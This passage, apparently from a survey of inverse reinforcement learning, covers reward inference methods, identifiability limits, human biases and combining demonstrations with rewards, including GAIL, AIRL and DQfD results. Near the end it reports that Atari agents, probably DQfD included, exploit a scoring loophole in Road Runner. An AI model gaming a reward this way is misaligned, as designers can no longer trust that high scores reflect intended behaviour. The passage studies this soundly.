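To narrow down the rewards that fit, the researchers favoured costs that change at a steady rate along a path and costs that keep falling during a demonstration. The second preference assumes that the demonstrator makes steady progress, which is reasonable for putting a plate in a rack but not for a task that requires a detour.

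In simulation, with 20 to 32 demonstrations per task, the method generally beat two earlier sampling methods at obstacle navigation, reaching and peg insertion. The researchers then taught a PR2 robot two tasks by guiding its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each. The table gives success rates, and "new policy" means one trained afterwards on the finished reward.

| Task | Relative entropy IRL, an earlier method | Guided cost learning, original policy | Guided cost learning, new policy |
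|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

In the plate task, the researchers' own hand-written cost had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate, which shows why someone might want to learn a reward instead. In the pouring task, the learned reward described good behaviour only near the movements the robot had already tried, so it was a poor guide for training a new policy. Finn and colleagues suggest that in such cases one can keep the policy already learned and discard the reward.

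### Imitation as a game

An engineer who needs only a policy may not need to learn a separate reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), proved that when maximum causal entropy IRL considers every possible reward and reinforcement learning then optimises the learned reward, the final policy has the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This means that it takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does, with later steps discounted.

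Matching a few recordings exactly would be a mistake, because the agent would have to avoid every state that happened to be missing from them. GAIL uses a neural network, the discriminator, to compare the two sets of behaviour more loosely. D(s, a) is its estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment.
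2. The discriminator learns to tell the learner's state–action pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. The learner takes a small reinforcement learning step, with −log D(s, a) as its reward.

If an action in some state is four times as common in the learner's behaviour as in the demonstrator's, an accurate discriminator gives it D = 0.8, and the learner receives a reward of −log 0.8 = 0.22. If the action is four times as common in the demonstrator's behaviour, D is 0.2 and the reward is 1.61. The learner therefore shifts towards actions that the demonstrator takes more often than it does.

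Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrations came from programs trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state–action pairs. The table gives scores on the true reward for four of the tasks, using the fewest demonstrations tried.

| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
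| HalfCheetah: run on two legs | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Ant: walk on four legs | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid: walk upright | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Reacher: reach a target with an arm | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not reported | −67.2 |

GAIL did about as well as the demonstrator on two of these tasks. Feature matching did worse than random actions on Ant, and cloning did best on Reacher. Although GAIL saved demonstrations, it needed about as much practice as the demonstrators had needed to learn from reward, which on Humanoid was 75 million state–action pairs.

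GAIL does not end with a useful reward. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 everywhere, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. Every action, good or bad, then earns −log 0.5 = 0.69. In the nine-cell room, where reaching the charger ends the run, a new robot trained on this constant reward would earn the most by never charging.

### Keeping a reward that works elsewhere

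Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept GAIL's game but changed the discriminator. In their method, AIRL, it estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)]

The program already has the learner's policy π, so it only has to learn f. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is again 0.5 everywhere. But f now equals log π(a | s), which still distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

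That is not yet a reward that works elsewhere. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the softened Bellman equation gives

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last two terms are a shaping reward with V as its potential, and they are harmless while the environment stays the same. But if a repair swaps the robot's controls so that "up" moves it down, a reward that the program has attached to "up" still encourages that action, even though it now takes the robot away from the charger.

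AIRL separates the two parts by building f from a reward term g and a potential h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The designer can then keep g, discard h, and train a new policy on g in the changed environment. In Fu and colleagues' tests, policies trained on the learned rewards worked even when the new environment differed significantly from the original, and AIRL greatly outperformed earlier methods.

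The split guarantees the right reward only under strong conditions. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), these include deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. If the demonstrator wanted to save battery power by avoiding sudden acceleration, for example, the reward would also depend on the action, and g(s) could not express it.

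### What economists call the same model

Economists have their own methods for inferring preferences from a series of choices. In 1987 John Rust, a co-author of the 2026 survey, published a model of when to replace bus engines. In such dynamic discrete choice models, the person always picks the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random amount that the observer can't see.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this model is mathematically the same as maximum causal entropy IRL if the hidden amounts follow a Gumbel probability distribution with matching scale and average. The same reward then produces the same choice probabilities in both, so no one could distinguish them using any number of recordings.

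The interpretation still matters for a robot, because a detour may be a mistake it should avoid, or the driver may have had a reason that the recording doesn't include. Both explanations fit the same choices, so someone has to supply other evidence to decide between them.

### Recovering rewards without the adversarial game

Economists often choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour by fixing the reward of one action in advance, for instance by assuming that doing nothing earns 0. The 2025 paper on classification and regression generalises this idea in a method called GenPQR. The method works because log π(a | s) is a reward that explains the observed behaviour. A designer can therefore estimate π by behavioural cloning, take its logarithm as an initial reward, and then adjust that reward to satisfy the chosen assumption.

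For a single decision, this takes one subtraction. Suppose someone chooses coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and nothing 10%. If nothing is worth 0, coffee is worth log 0.6 − log 0.1 = 1.79 and tea is worth log 0.3 − log 0.1 = 1.10. In longer tasks, GenPQR also has to account for what happens later. If a₀ is the action with a reward of 0, it solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γ × the expected Q(s′, a₀)

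R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀)

A classifier estimates π, and repeated regression estimates Q. An earlier method, DeepPQR, fitted part of this calculation using only the steps where the demonstrator took a₀. In a simulated task with 200 recordings in which a₀ was rare, GenPQR cut the average squared error in the reward from 2.60 to 0.91. With 2,500 recordings and a common a₀, the difference was much smaller, 0.70 against 0.60. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

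The first of these comparisons took its policy estimate from AIRL, so it still depended on adversarial training. Another test, with 20 actions, used plain behavioural cloning and added extra recordings that showed outcomes but not actions. With 5,000 of these recordings, GenPQR's error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when it relied on the zero-reward action alone.

In these simulations, the true reward for a₀ was 0. If doing nothing has a negative reward in a real task, the recovered reward is wrong, though it still compares policies correctly in the original environment. It may mislead a designer who uses it to predict behaviour after the transitions change, which is the case AIRL was meant to handle.

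### Inferring what a language model learned to value

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward learned from people's judgements. Outsiders usually can't inspect that reward. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to infer it from the models' answers.

They first trained several models to write less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward, so that they would know the correct answer. They then collected answers from each model before and after this training. In each pair, they treated the later answer as the preferred one. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the numbers with which a pretrained language model represents an answer. Because a whole answer counts as one action, the method doesn't have to plan ahead. One version uses the maximum entropy formula for two options:

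P(later answer preferred) = exp(Δ/τ) / (exp(Δ/τ) + 1)

Here Δ is the later answer's reward minus the earlier one's, and τ is a temperature. With Δ = 2 and τ = 1, the probability is 0.88.

Standard IRL counts every pair equally. Patel and colleagues emphasized pairs whose two members the current reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally, and trained a second set of weights on those pairs with a stricter loss. The resulting rewards matched the true reward better than those from standard IRL. Retraining the original models with them also reduced toxicity more, almost as much as retraining with the true reward.

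Patel and colleagues also proved that the stricter requirements leave fewer rewards that fit. This helps only if the correct reward is still among them. Training doesn't make every answer less toxic, so some pairs probably have the wrong answer marked as preferred. A correct reward would rank those pairs in the opposite order from their labels, and the method would then give them extra weight. The researchers reduce that weight as training continues, which limits the damage but doesn't identify the mislabeled pairs.

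## How much of a person's reward can behaviour reveal?

Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward that fits the demonstrator's recorded behaviour, but the demonstrator may have had a different reward. This is true even if the observer has unlimited recordings and knows exactly how the demonstrator chooses actions. The observer can also be wrong about how the demonstrator chooses, because people give in to temptation, plan badly and hold false beliefs. Recordings from a second environment can often show which reward is right, but no number of environments is enough if the observer doesn't know how the demonstrator chooses.

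### Two rewards, one behaviour

Take the robot that moves between a hallway and a dock, and suppose a person steers it by pressing button A for the dock or button B for the hallway. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the person favours better actions without always choosing them, as maximum causal entropy IRL assumes. Two people with different aims could press the buttons in exactly the same way:

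- Dana wants the robot docked. Each step that begins at the dock is worth 1 to her, whichever button she presses.
- Ben likes pressing A. Each press of A is worth 0.9 to him, wherever the robot is.

For Dana, A is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 more than B because it puts the robot at the dock for its next step. A is also worth 0.9 more to Ben, but he gets that reward immediately and doesn't care where the robot goes. Both therefore press A with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1), or 71%, in either place.

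Ben's reward is Dana's reward plus a shaping reward whose potential is 1 at the dock and 0 in the hallway. For example, pressing A at the dock earns Dana 1, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, so Ben earns 0.9.

As with any shaping reward, confusing the two rewards does no harm until the environment changes. If a repair swaps the wires, Dana switches to pressing B 71% of the time, while Ben keeps pressing A. An agent that inferred Ben's reward from Dana's behaviour would keep sending her robot away from the dock.

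Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that potentials account for all the ambiguity that remains with this kind of demonstrator. If the observer knows the policy π and the transitions, every reward that fits has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the expected v(s′)

Here λ measures how random the demonstrator's choices are (it is 1 in the example). For any function v of the state, the formula gives a reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. The behaviour alone therefore contains no direct information about how good each state is.

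Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n of the reward's numbers remain free. In the button example, two of the four numbers are free. One is a constant added to every reward, which never affects behaviour. The other is how much better it is to be at the dock than in the hallway, and Dana and Ben differ in this second number.

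### What a second environment adds

An observer who sees the same person with the wires swapped can tell Dana from Ben. Disconnecting both buttons would also work, because Dana would then press them equally often, since neither moves the robot, while Ben would still press A 71% of the time. A change in patience would distinguish them too. With γ = 0.5, Dana would press A only 62% of the time, while Ben would stay at 71%.

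Cao and colleagues worked out when two environments are enough. A mistake in the reward goes unnoticed only if it looks like a shaping reward in both of them. Let w be a potential in the first environment and w̃ one in the second, which may have a different discount factor γ̃. The unnoticed mistakes are the solutions of

w(s) − γ × the expected w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × the expected w̃(s′), for every state and action

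where the expectation on each side uses that environment's transitions. If every solution has a constant w or a constant w̃, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. There is one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds when the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

Two environments can satisfy this condition and still be too similar to help in practice. If Dana's discount factor changed only from 0.9 to 0.89, she would press A 70.9% of the time and Ben would press it 71.1% of the time. The observer would need nearly 200,000 presses for that difference to reach two standard errors.

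One environment can be enough if the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state, as AIRL does. That assumption rules out Ben. But it isn't enough on a chessboard where a robot must move to a neighbouring square at every step, because the robot always alternates between black and white. Adding c to the reward on every black square and subtracting c/γ on every white one changes the total by an amount that depends only on the starting colour. If the robot can also stay where it is, for instance by bumping into a wall, it no longer has to alternate and the ambiguity disappears.

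Chance creates a further ambiguity when the reward can depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose a jump succeeds half the time. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 1 for either outcome, so no behaviour in that environment can distinguish them. On better ground, where every jump succeeds, the first gives 2 and the second gives 1. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that rewards that rank all policies the same way in a given environment differ only by a potential, a positive scale factor and this kind of redistribution among outcomes.

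### Which data leave which ambiguities?

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues compare sources of data by grouping together the rewards that would produce the same data from each source. A source is good enough for a purpose if all the rewards in each group lead to the same result for that purpose. Recordings of Dana are good enough for operating the original buttons, but not the rewired ones.

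Which rewards an observer can tell apart depends on the kind of data. Suppose the observer asks Dana and Ben to compare two single steps, pressing A in the hallway and pressing B at the dock. Dana prefers the dock step, which gives her a reward of 1 rather than 0, and Ben prefers the hallway step, which gives him 0.9 rather than 0. But if the observer asks them to compare two endless runs from the same starting place, they always agree, because the potentials cancel everywhere except at the start.

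Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous as that quantity. For example, if two rewards lead to the same policy, no analysis of behaviour recorded from that policy can tell them apart.

### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so a designer who can alter the environment needs to know which alterations are worth making. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to watch the demonstrator. It first watches in every available environment. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable enough, it picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least well. After this warm-up, the upper bound on the loss from using the learned reward in any available environment is roughly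 inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are.

The researchers tested this on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The ten training environments were either all about equally different from one another or a mixture of similar and unusual ones. Each learner received 100 recordings from a simulated demonstrator, and the researchers then measured its worst loss across 1,000 new environments. Lower numbers in the table are better.

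| Method | Equally different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses, without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learner chooses, after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments helped most in the mixed set, where taking turns wastes recordings on environments that reveal the same things. The last two rows show that IRL does not always transfer better than plain copying, since a reward learned in a single environment did worse here.

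In a second test, with 100 mazes, the learner without a warm-up needed 20 recordings to match the result of taking turns with 100. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. Such mazes, like the disconnected buttons, show whether the demonstrator cares about anything besides the goals. If the demonstrator wanders at random, all the reachable squares must be equally good.

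The version without a warm-up did better in both tests, although the guarantee covers only the version with one. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how random the demonstrator's choices are. The experiments used small environments and no human demonstrators.

Researchers often have only one set of recordings. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three ways an agent can still act in a new environment. It can use an arbitrary reward that fits the recordings, choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, or choose the policy with the smallest average loss. Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging, but the result depends on how much weight each reward gets. Giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies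 more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli derive weights that avoid this bias.

### Is it a mistake or a preference?

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator chooses. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the observer doesn't know this. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the time needed. An observer who assumes that people are rational apart from random mistakes has no reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

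Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the problem is. They split a person into a reward R and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only the actions. If a person steers the robot in the nine-cell room straight to its charger, at least three explanations fit:

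- The person wants the robot to reach the charger and plans well.
- The person wants the opposite, a reward of −R, and always chooses the action that is worst by that standard.
- The person wants nothing, a reward of zero, and follows a fixed rule that happens to lead to the charger.

Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can cover all of them. The anti-rational planner makes the worst choice everywhere, and the fixed rule can list what the person does in every possible situation. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the reward and produces the behaviour regardless. An agent that assumes nothing about the planner therefore has no safe course of action, because whatever it does, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

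Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which reward a person has. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The person's behaviour can be computed from any pair that fits it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The fixed rule needs only that program and a few extra lines, so it is among the simplest explanations. The anti-rational explanation needs the same program as the rational one plus two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish R from −R.

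They also argued for the conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the fixed rule. A full account of someone's biases has to include how strong each one is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a description of behaviour alone can't determine which actions are mistakes. If the conjecture is wrong, the problem with −R remains.

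The proof requires a programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Program length depends on the language, so without this requirement someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. The requirement seems fair, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't make simplicity a reliable guide to the true explanation either.

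Evidence other than behaviour might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker. She may want to win money and think her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and infer from his confidence that his cards are stronger. Someone who could read the program in her head might see which calculation she made, but they would first have to know what each part of the program stands for, which again takes assumptions.

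People infer each other's wishes every day, and often agree on what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions, and propose that designers find the smallest sufficient set and build it in openly.

### Writing the biases down

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specified the possible mistakes in advance. Their model allows people to have false beliefs and to discount the future hyperbolically, multiplying the value of a reward d days away by 1 / (1 + kd). With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by about $3.44 to $3.23. A person with these preferences can therefore plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100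 when day 30 arrives.

In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she goes into the shop. She could have gone to a closer branch if she had wanted doughnuts from the start, so the program infers either that her choices are very random or that she preferred the café when she set out and did not foresee the temptation. If a person takes a detour around the shop, the program can infer that they were avoiding temptation, or that they were heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

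In another example, an imaginary diner chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people who judged the same trips agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Agreement with the judges also shows only that the program's assumptions match theirs, because an imaginary diner has no true preferences to check against.

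### Learning the biases from data

A list of biases is bound to be incomplete, so Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, mistakes included. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to rule out the anti-rational explanation, and tried two ways of doing so. One version was given the person's reward for some of the tasks. The other started with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour, which assumes that people are close to optimal.

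The tests used 8,000 demonstrations in random 14 by 14 grids, from 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward. "Tempted" demonstrators discount future rewards hyperbolically and don't foresee their own temptation.

| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal choices | Network assumes noisy choices | Learned biases, some rewards known | Learned biases, no rewards known | Exact planner |
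|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Tempted | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Tempted and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the biases worked better on average than either fixed assumption. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact planning program, and this hurt the results more than learning the biases helped. That was true for demonstrators without noise, but with noisy ones the exact planner often failed badly, so learning the biases did better overall across the 12 kinds of demonstrator.

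When the researchers trained without the near-optimal starting point, the average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice, since the network could fit the demonstrations but nothing in its training favoured the right reward.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so a designer needs to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate show that, if the model can account for everything the demonstrator does, an error is harmless exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model would predict for some reward equivalent to their own.

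Suppose an observer using Bayesian IRL sets the reliability α to 10 when it is really 5. The inferred reward is then half the true size, which is harmless because it ranks policies the same way.

An error in the discount factor can be much worse. Suppose a person with γ = 0.5 and α = 1 chooses between a snack worth 1 now and a meal worth 3 two steps later. The discounted value of the meal is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the person takes the snack 56% of the time. An observer who knows the snack's value but assumes γ = 0.9 infers that the meal is worth (1 − 0.25) / 0.81, or about 0.93. A robot using that estimate brings the snack when both are equally close, even though the person values the meal three times as much.

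*Human irrationality* (2021) found that a person's biases sometimes help an observer who knows about them to infer the person's reward. Treating a biased person as merely noisy harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one case, a person who looked only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An observer who treated the person as merely noisy concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one.

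A tiny error in predicted behaviour can correspond to a large error in the inferred reward. In a single noisy choice between two options, with rewards inferred from logarithms as in the coffee and tea example, someone who picks the worse option once in 1,000 times has an inferred reward difference of 6.9. If they pick it once in a million times, the difference is 13.8. The inferred difference has doubled, although fewer than one choice in 1,000 has changed. It keeps growing without limit as the worse choice becomes rarer.

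Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small, deliberately constructed biases can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also found conditions they consider reasonable under which this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so improving the model improves the inferred reward. Their experiments with simulated and human data supported the theory.

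### Learning from demonstrators who are all imperfect

Another option is to bound the size of the mistakes without modelling them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a limit, ε, on how far their return can fall below the best possible. Their method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Suppose two drivers each have a limit of 0.1. The method rejects a reward under which one driver's return is 0.05 below the best possible and the other's is 0.3 below.

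These limits are what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A tight enough limit rules out −R, because someone who scores well on a task under R usually scores very badly under −R.

Kim and colleagues proved that the method can recover suitable rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided their strengths together cover the task. They tested this in a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The table shows how far the policy that is optimal under the true reward fell short of the maximum under the inferred reward, so zero would be ideal.

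| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on mistakes | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved, because it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past most of the portals. In a test with a small language model, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one about 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32% across the tests, which is worse than guessing.

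The method still leaves many rewards that fit, including a constant one. Kim and colleagues choose among them by looking for the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor. The designer also has to set the limits, which can exclude the true reward if they are too strict and rule out very little if they are too loose. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results, which requires another way to judge whether the results are good.

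## What is gained by combining demonstrations with a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the whole goal from behaviour. A designer who can recognise success may not need it, because a sparse reward for finishing the task is often easy to write. Suay, Brys and colleagues, in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people also find such a reward easy to interpret. An agent acting at random would rarely earn this reward, but demonstrations can show it how. The agent can then use the reward to learn to avoid the demonstrator's mistakes.

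Suppose a person steers the robot in the nine-cell room up, down, up, up, right and right. A clone may learn the detour too. An agent that also receives 1 for reaching the charger can learn that this six-move route is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590 from the start, while the direct route is worth 0.729.

### What should the agent learn from a demonstration?

*Learning From Demonstration* (Schaal, 1997) compared four things an agent could learn from a demonstration before it starts practising: the value function V, the Q-function, the policy, and a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

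The first task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The agent had to swing it back and forth to build up momentum, but too much would carry it past the top. Schaal supplied five successful demonstrations. An agent that began with the demonstrated policy could swing the pendulum up immediately, but took as long to learn to balance it as an agent without demonstrations. Starting with a model or a value function from the demonstrations did not speed up learning. Accurate values require experience across the whole range of states, and five demonstrations cover only a small part of it.

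The model became useful when the agent could use it to practise, making five simulated attempts after each real one. With a model learned from the demonstrations, the agent needed only two or three real attempts to swing the pendulum up and keep it upright.

The second task was to balance a pole that started almost upright on a moving cart. This task is nearly linear, so the value functions have a simple form that the agent can fit quickly. Every method benefited from a 30-second demonstration. The Q-learning agent came close to the best policy after about 120 seconds without dropping the pole, but this version of Q-learning needs an initial policy that already keeps the pole up.

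Schaal then had a robot arm balance a pole after its cameras had recorded a person doing it for 30 seconds. Copying the person's policy was unreliable, partly because the images arrived about 120 milliseconds late and people rely on information that cameras don't capture. Learning a model of the pole's motion was easier, and with that model the robot succeeded on its first attempt, compared with 10 to 20 attempts without a demonstration. The method worked with different poles and with demonstrations from anyone in the laboratory. In all these tasks, the written reward defined success, and the demonstrations helped most by showing how the pole moves.

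### Turning demonstrations into a potential

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, used demonstrations as hints. They gave a high potential to any action that the demonstrator had taken in a similar state:

Φ(s, a) = the largest value of exp(−d² / 2σ) over the demonstrated states where the person took action a

Here d is the distance between s and the demonstrated state, with every measurement rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and σ sets how far each demonstration's influence reaches. An action demonstrated in exactly state s has a potential of 1. With σ = 0.2, the potential falls to 0.80 at a distance of 0.3 and to 0.41 at 0.6. An action that nobody demonstrated has a potential of 0.

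The agent can use the potential Φ to initialize its estimate of Q, to shape the reward, or both. A bad demonstration can at worst slow learning, as with any potential that is used correctly.

Brys and colleagues tested combining demonstrations with a reward in a version of Super Mario Bros., using a single recorded run as the demonstration each time. The four kinds of demonstrator averaged between 962 and 2,619 points. With all four, shaping learned at least as quickly as the alternatives and its final policies were as good. Plain cloning did worst with human demonstrations, which were inconsistent because people reacted slowly and sometimes paused to think.

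In pole balancing, shaping needed far shorter demonstrations than cloning to produce a nearly optimal policy. With the longest demonstrations, 4,096 steps, cloning did better. Five percent of the demonstrator's moves were random, and the cloning program averaged them out, whereas the potential encouraged the learner to repeat each one. The designer also has to choose σ, the size of the potential Φ, and how to apply it. Using Φ both as a starting estimate and for shaping worked best in pole balancing, but using it only as a starting estimate worked better in Mario.

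### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues combined copying and Q-learning in a single neural network that estimates Q for Atari games. Their method, DQfD, trains the network on human recordings alone for 750,000 updates before the agent starts to play.

Ordinary Q-learning goes wrong at this first stage. Each update uses the highest estimate among the possible next actions, including actions that the person never took. If one of those has an accidental estimate of 5 when the best action is really worth 1, the update passes the 5 back to earlier states, and nothing in the recordings corrects it. Hester and colleagues therefore added a margin loss that keeps the demonstrator's action on top:

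J = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and l(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the network estimates a value of 1.0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.5 for the best alternative, the loss is 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the estimate for the best alternative is at least 0.8 below the estimate for the demonstrator's action.

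The margin loss alone would only teach the network to copy, because it doesn't connect the estimates to the rewards. DQfD therefore adds two Q-learning losses, one computed over one step and one over ten. With the ten-step loss, a rare reward affects the estimates for earlier steps in a recording more quickly. A fourth loss discourages large network weights to limit overfitting.

As the agent plays, its experience goes into a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which training draws examples. When the buffer is full, new steps replace the agent's oldest ones, but the demonstrations stay permanently. Training favours examples whose value the network predicted badly and gives demonstrations a bonus, so the proportion of demonstrations it draws adjusts automatically. In the hardest games, this proportion rose during training as the agent reached new screens where it needed demonstrations.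 The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, so it doesn't teach the agent to copy its own bad moves.

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 games. A person played each game three to twelve times, giving 5,574 to 75,472 steps of demonstration per game. Over the first million steps of practice, DQfD beat a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 games. That agent needed 83 million steps, on average, to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the person's best score in 14 games, while plain cloning fell short of the person in every game. The table gives six examples, with the agents' scores averaged over their best three million steps.

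| Game | Person's best | DQfD | No demonstrations | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where random play almost never earns points, such as Montezuma's Revenge. In other games, they mainly gave the agent a faster start. By these scores, the agent without demonstrations finished ahead in 22 of the 42 games, sometimes by a lot, as in Video Pinball. One possible reason is that the margin loss keeps pushing the agent towards the demonstrator's actions even after it has found better ones.

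Even with a game score available, the reward needed some design. Standard agents of this kind counted every positive reward as at most 1, so in Private Eye a reward of 25,000 counted the same as one of 10. Hester and colleagues instead used the logarithm of 1 plus the reward, which turns 25,000 into 10.1 and 10 into 2.4. This made the larger reward count for more, but five rewards of 10 still outweighed one of 25,000.

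In Road Runner, agents typically earn very high scores by exploiting a loophole in the scoring, with play that looks nothing like a human's. DQfD started from recordings of a person playing normally, but it still matched the score of the agent without demonstrations, which was more than double the person's best, so it had probably found the exploit too. When a method keeps maximising the reward, demonstrations influence where the agent starts but don't fix a faulty reward.

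*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later used DQfD with a reward model in place of the game's score.

### Robots that insert plugs and stack blocks

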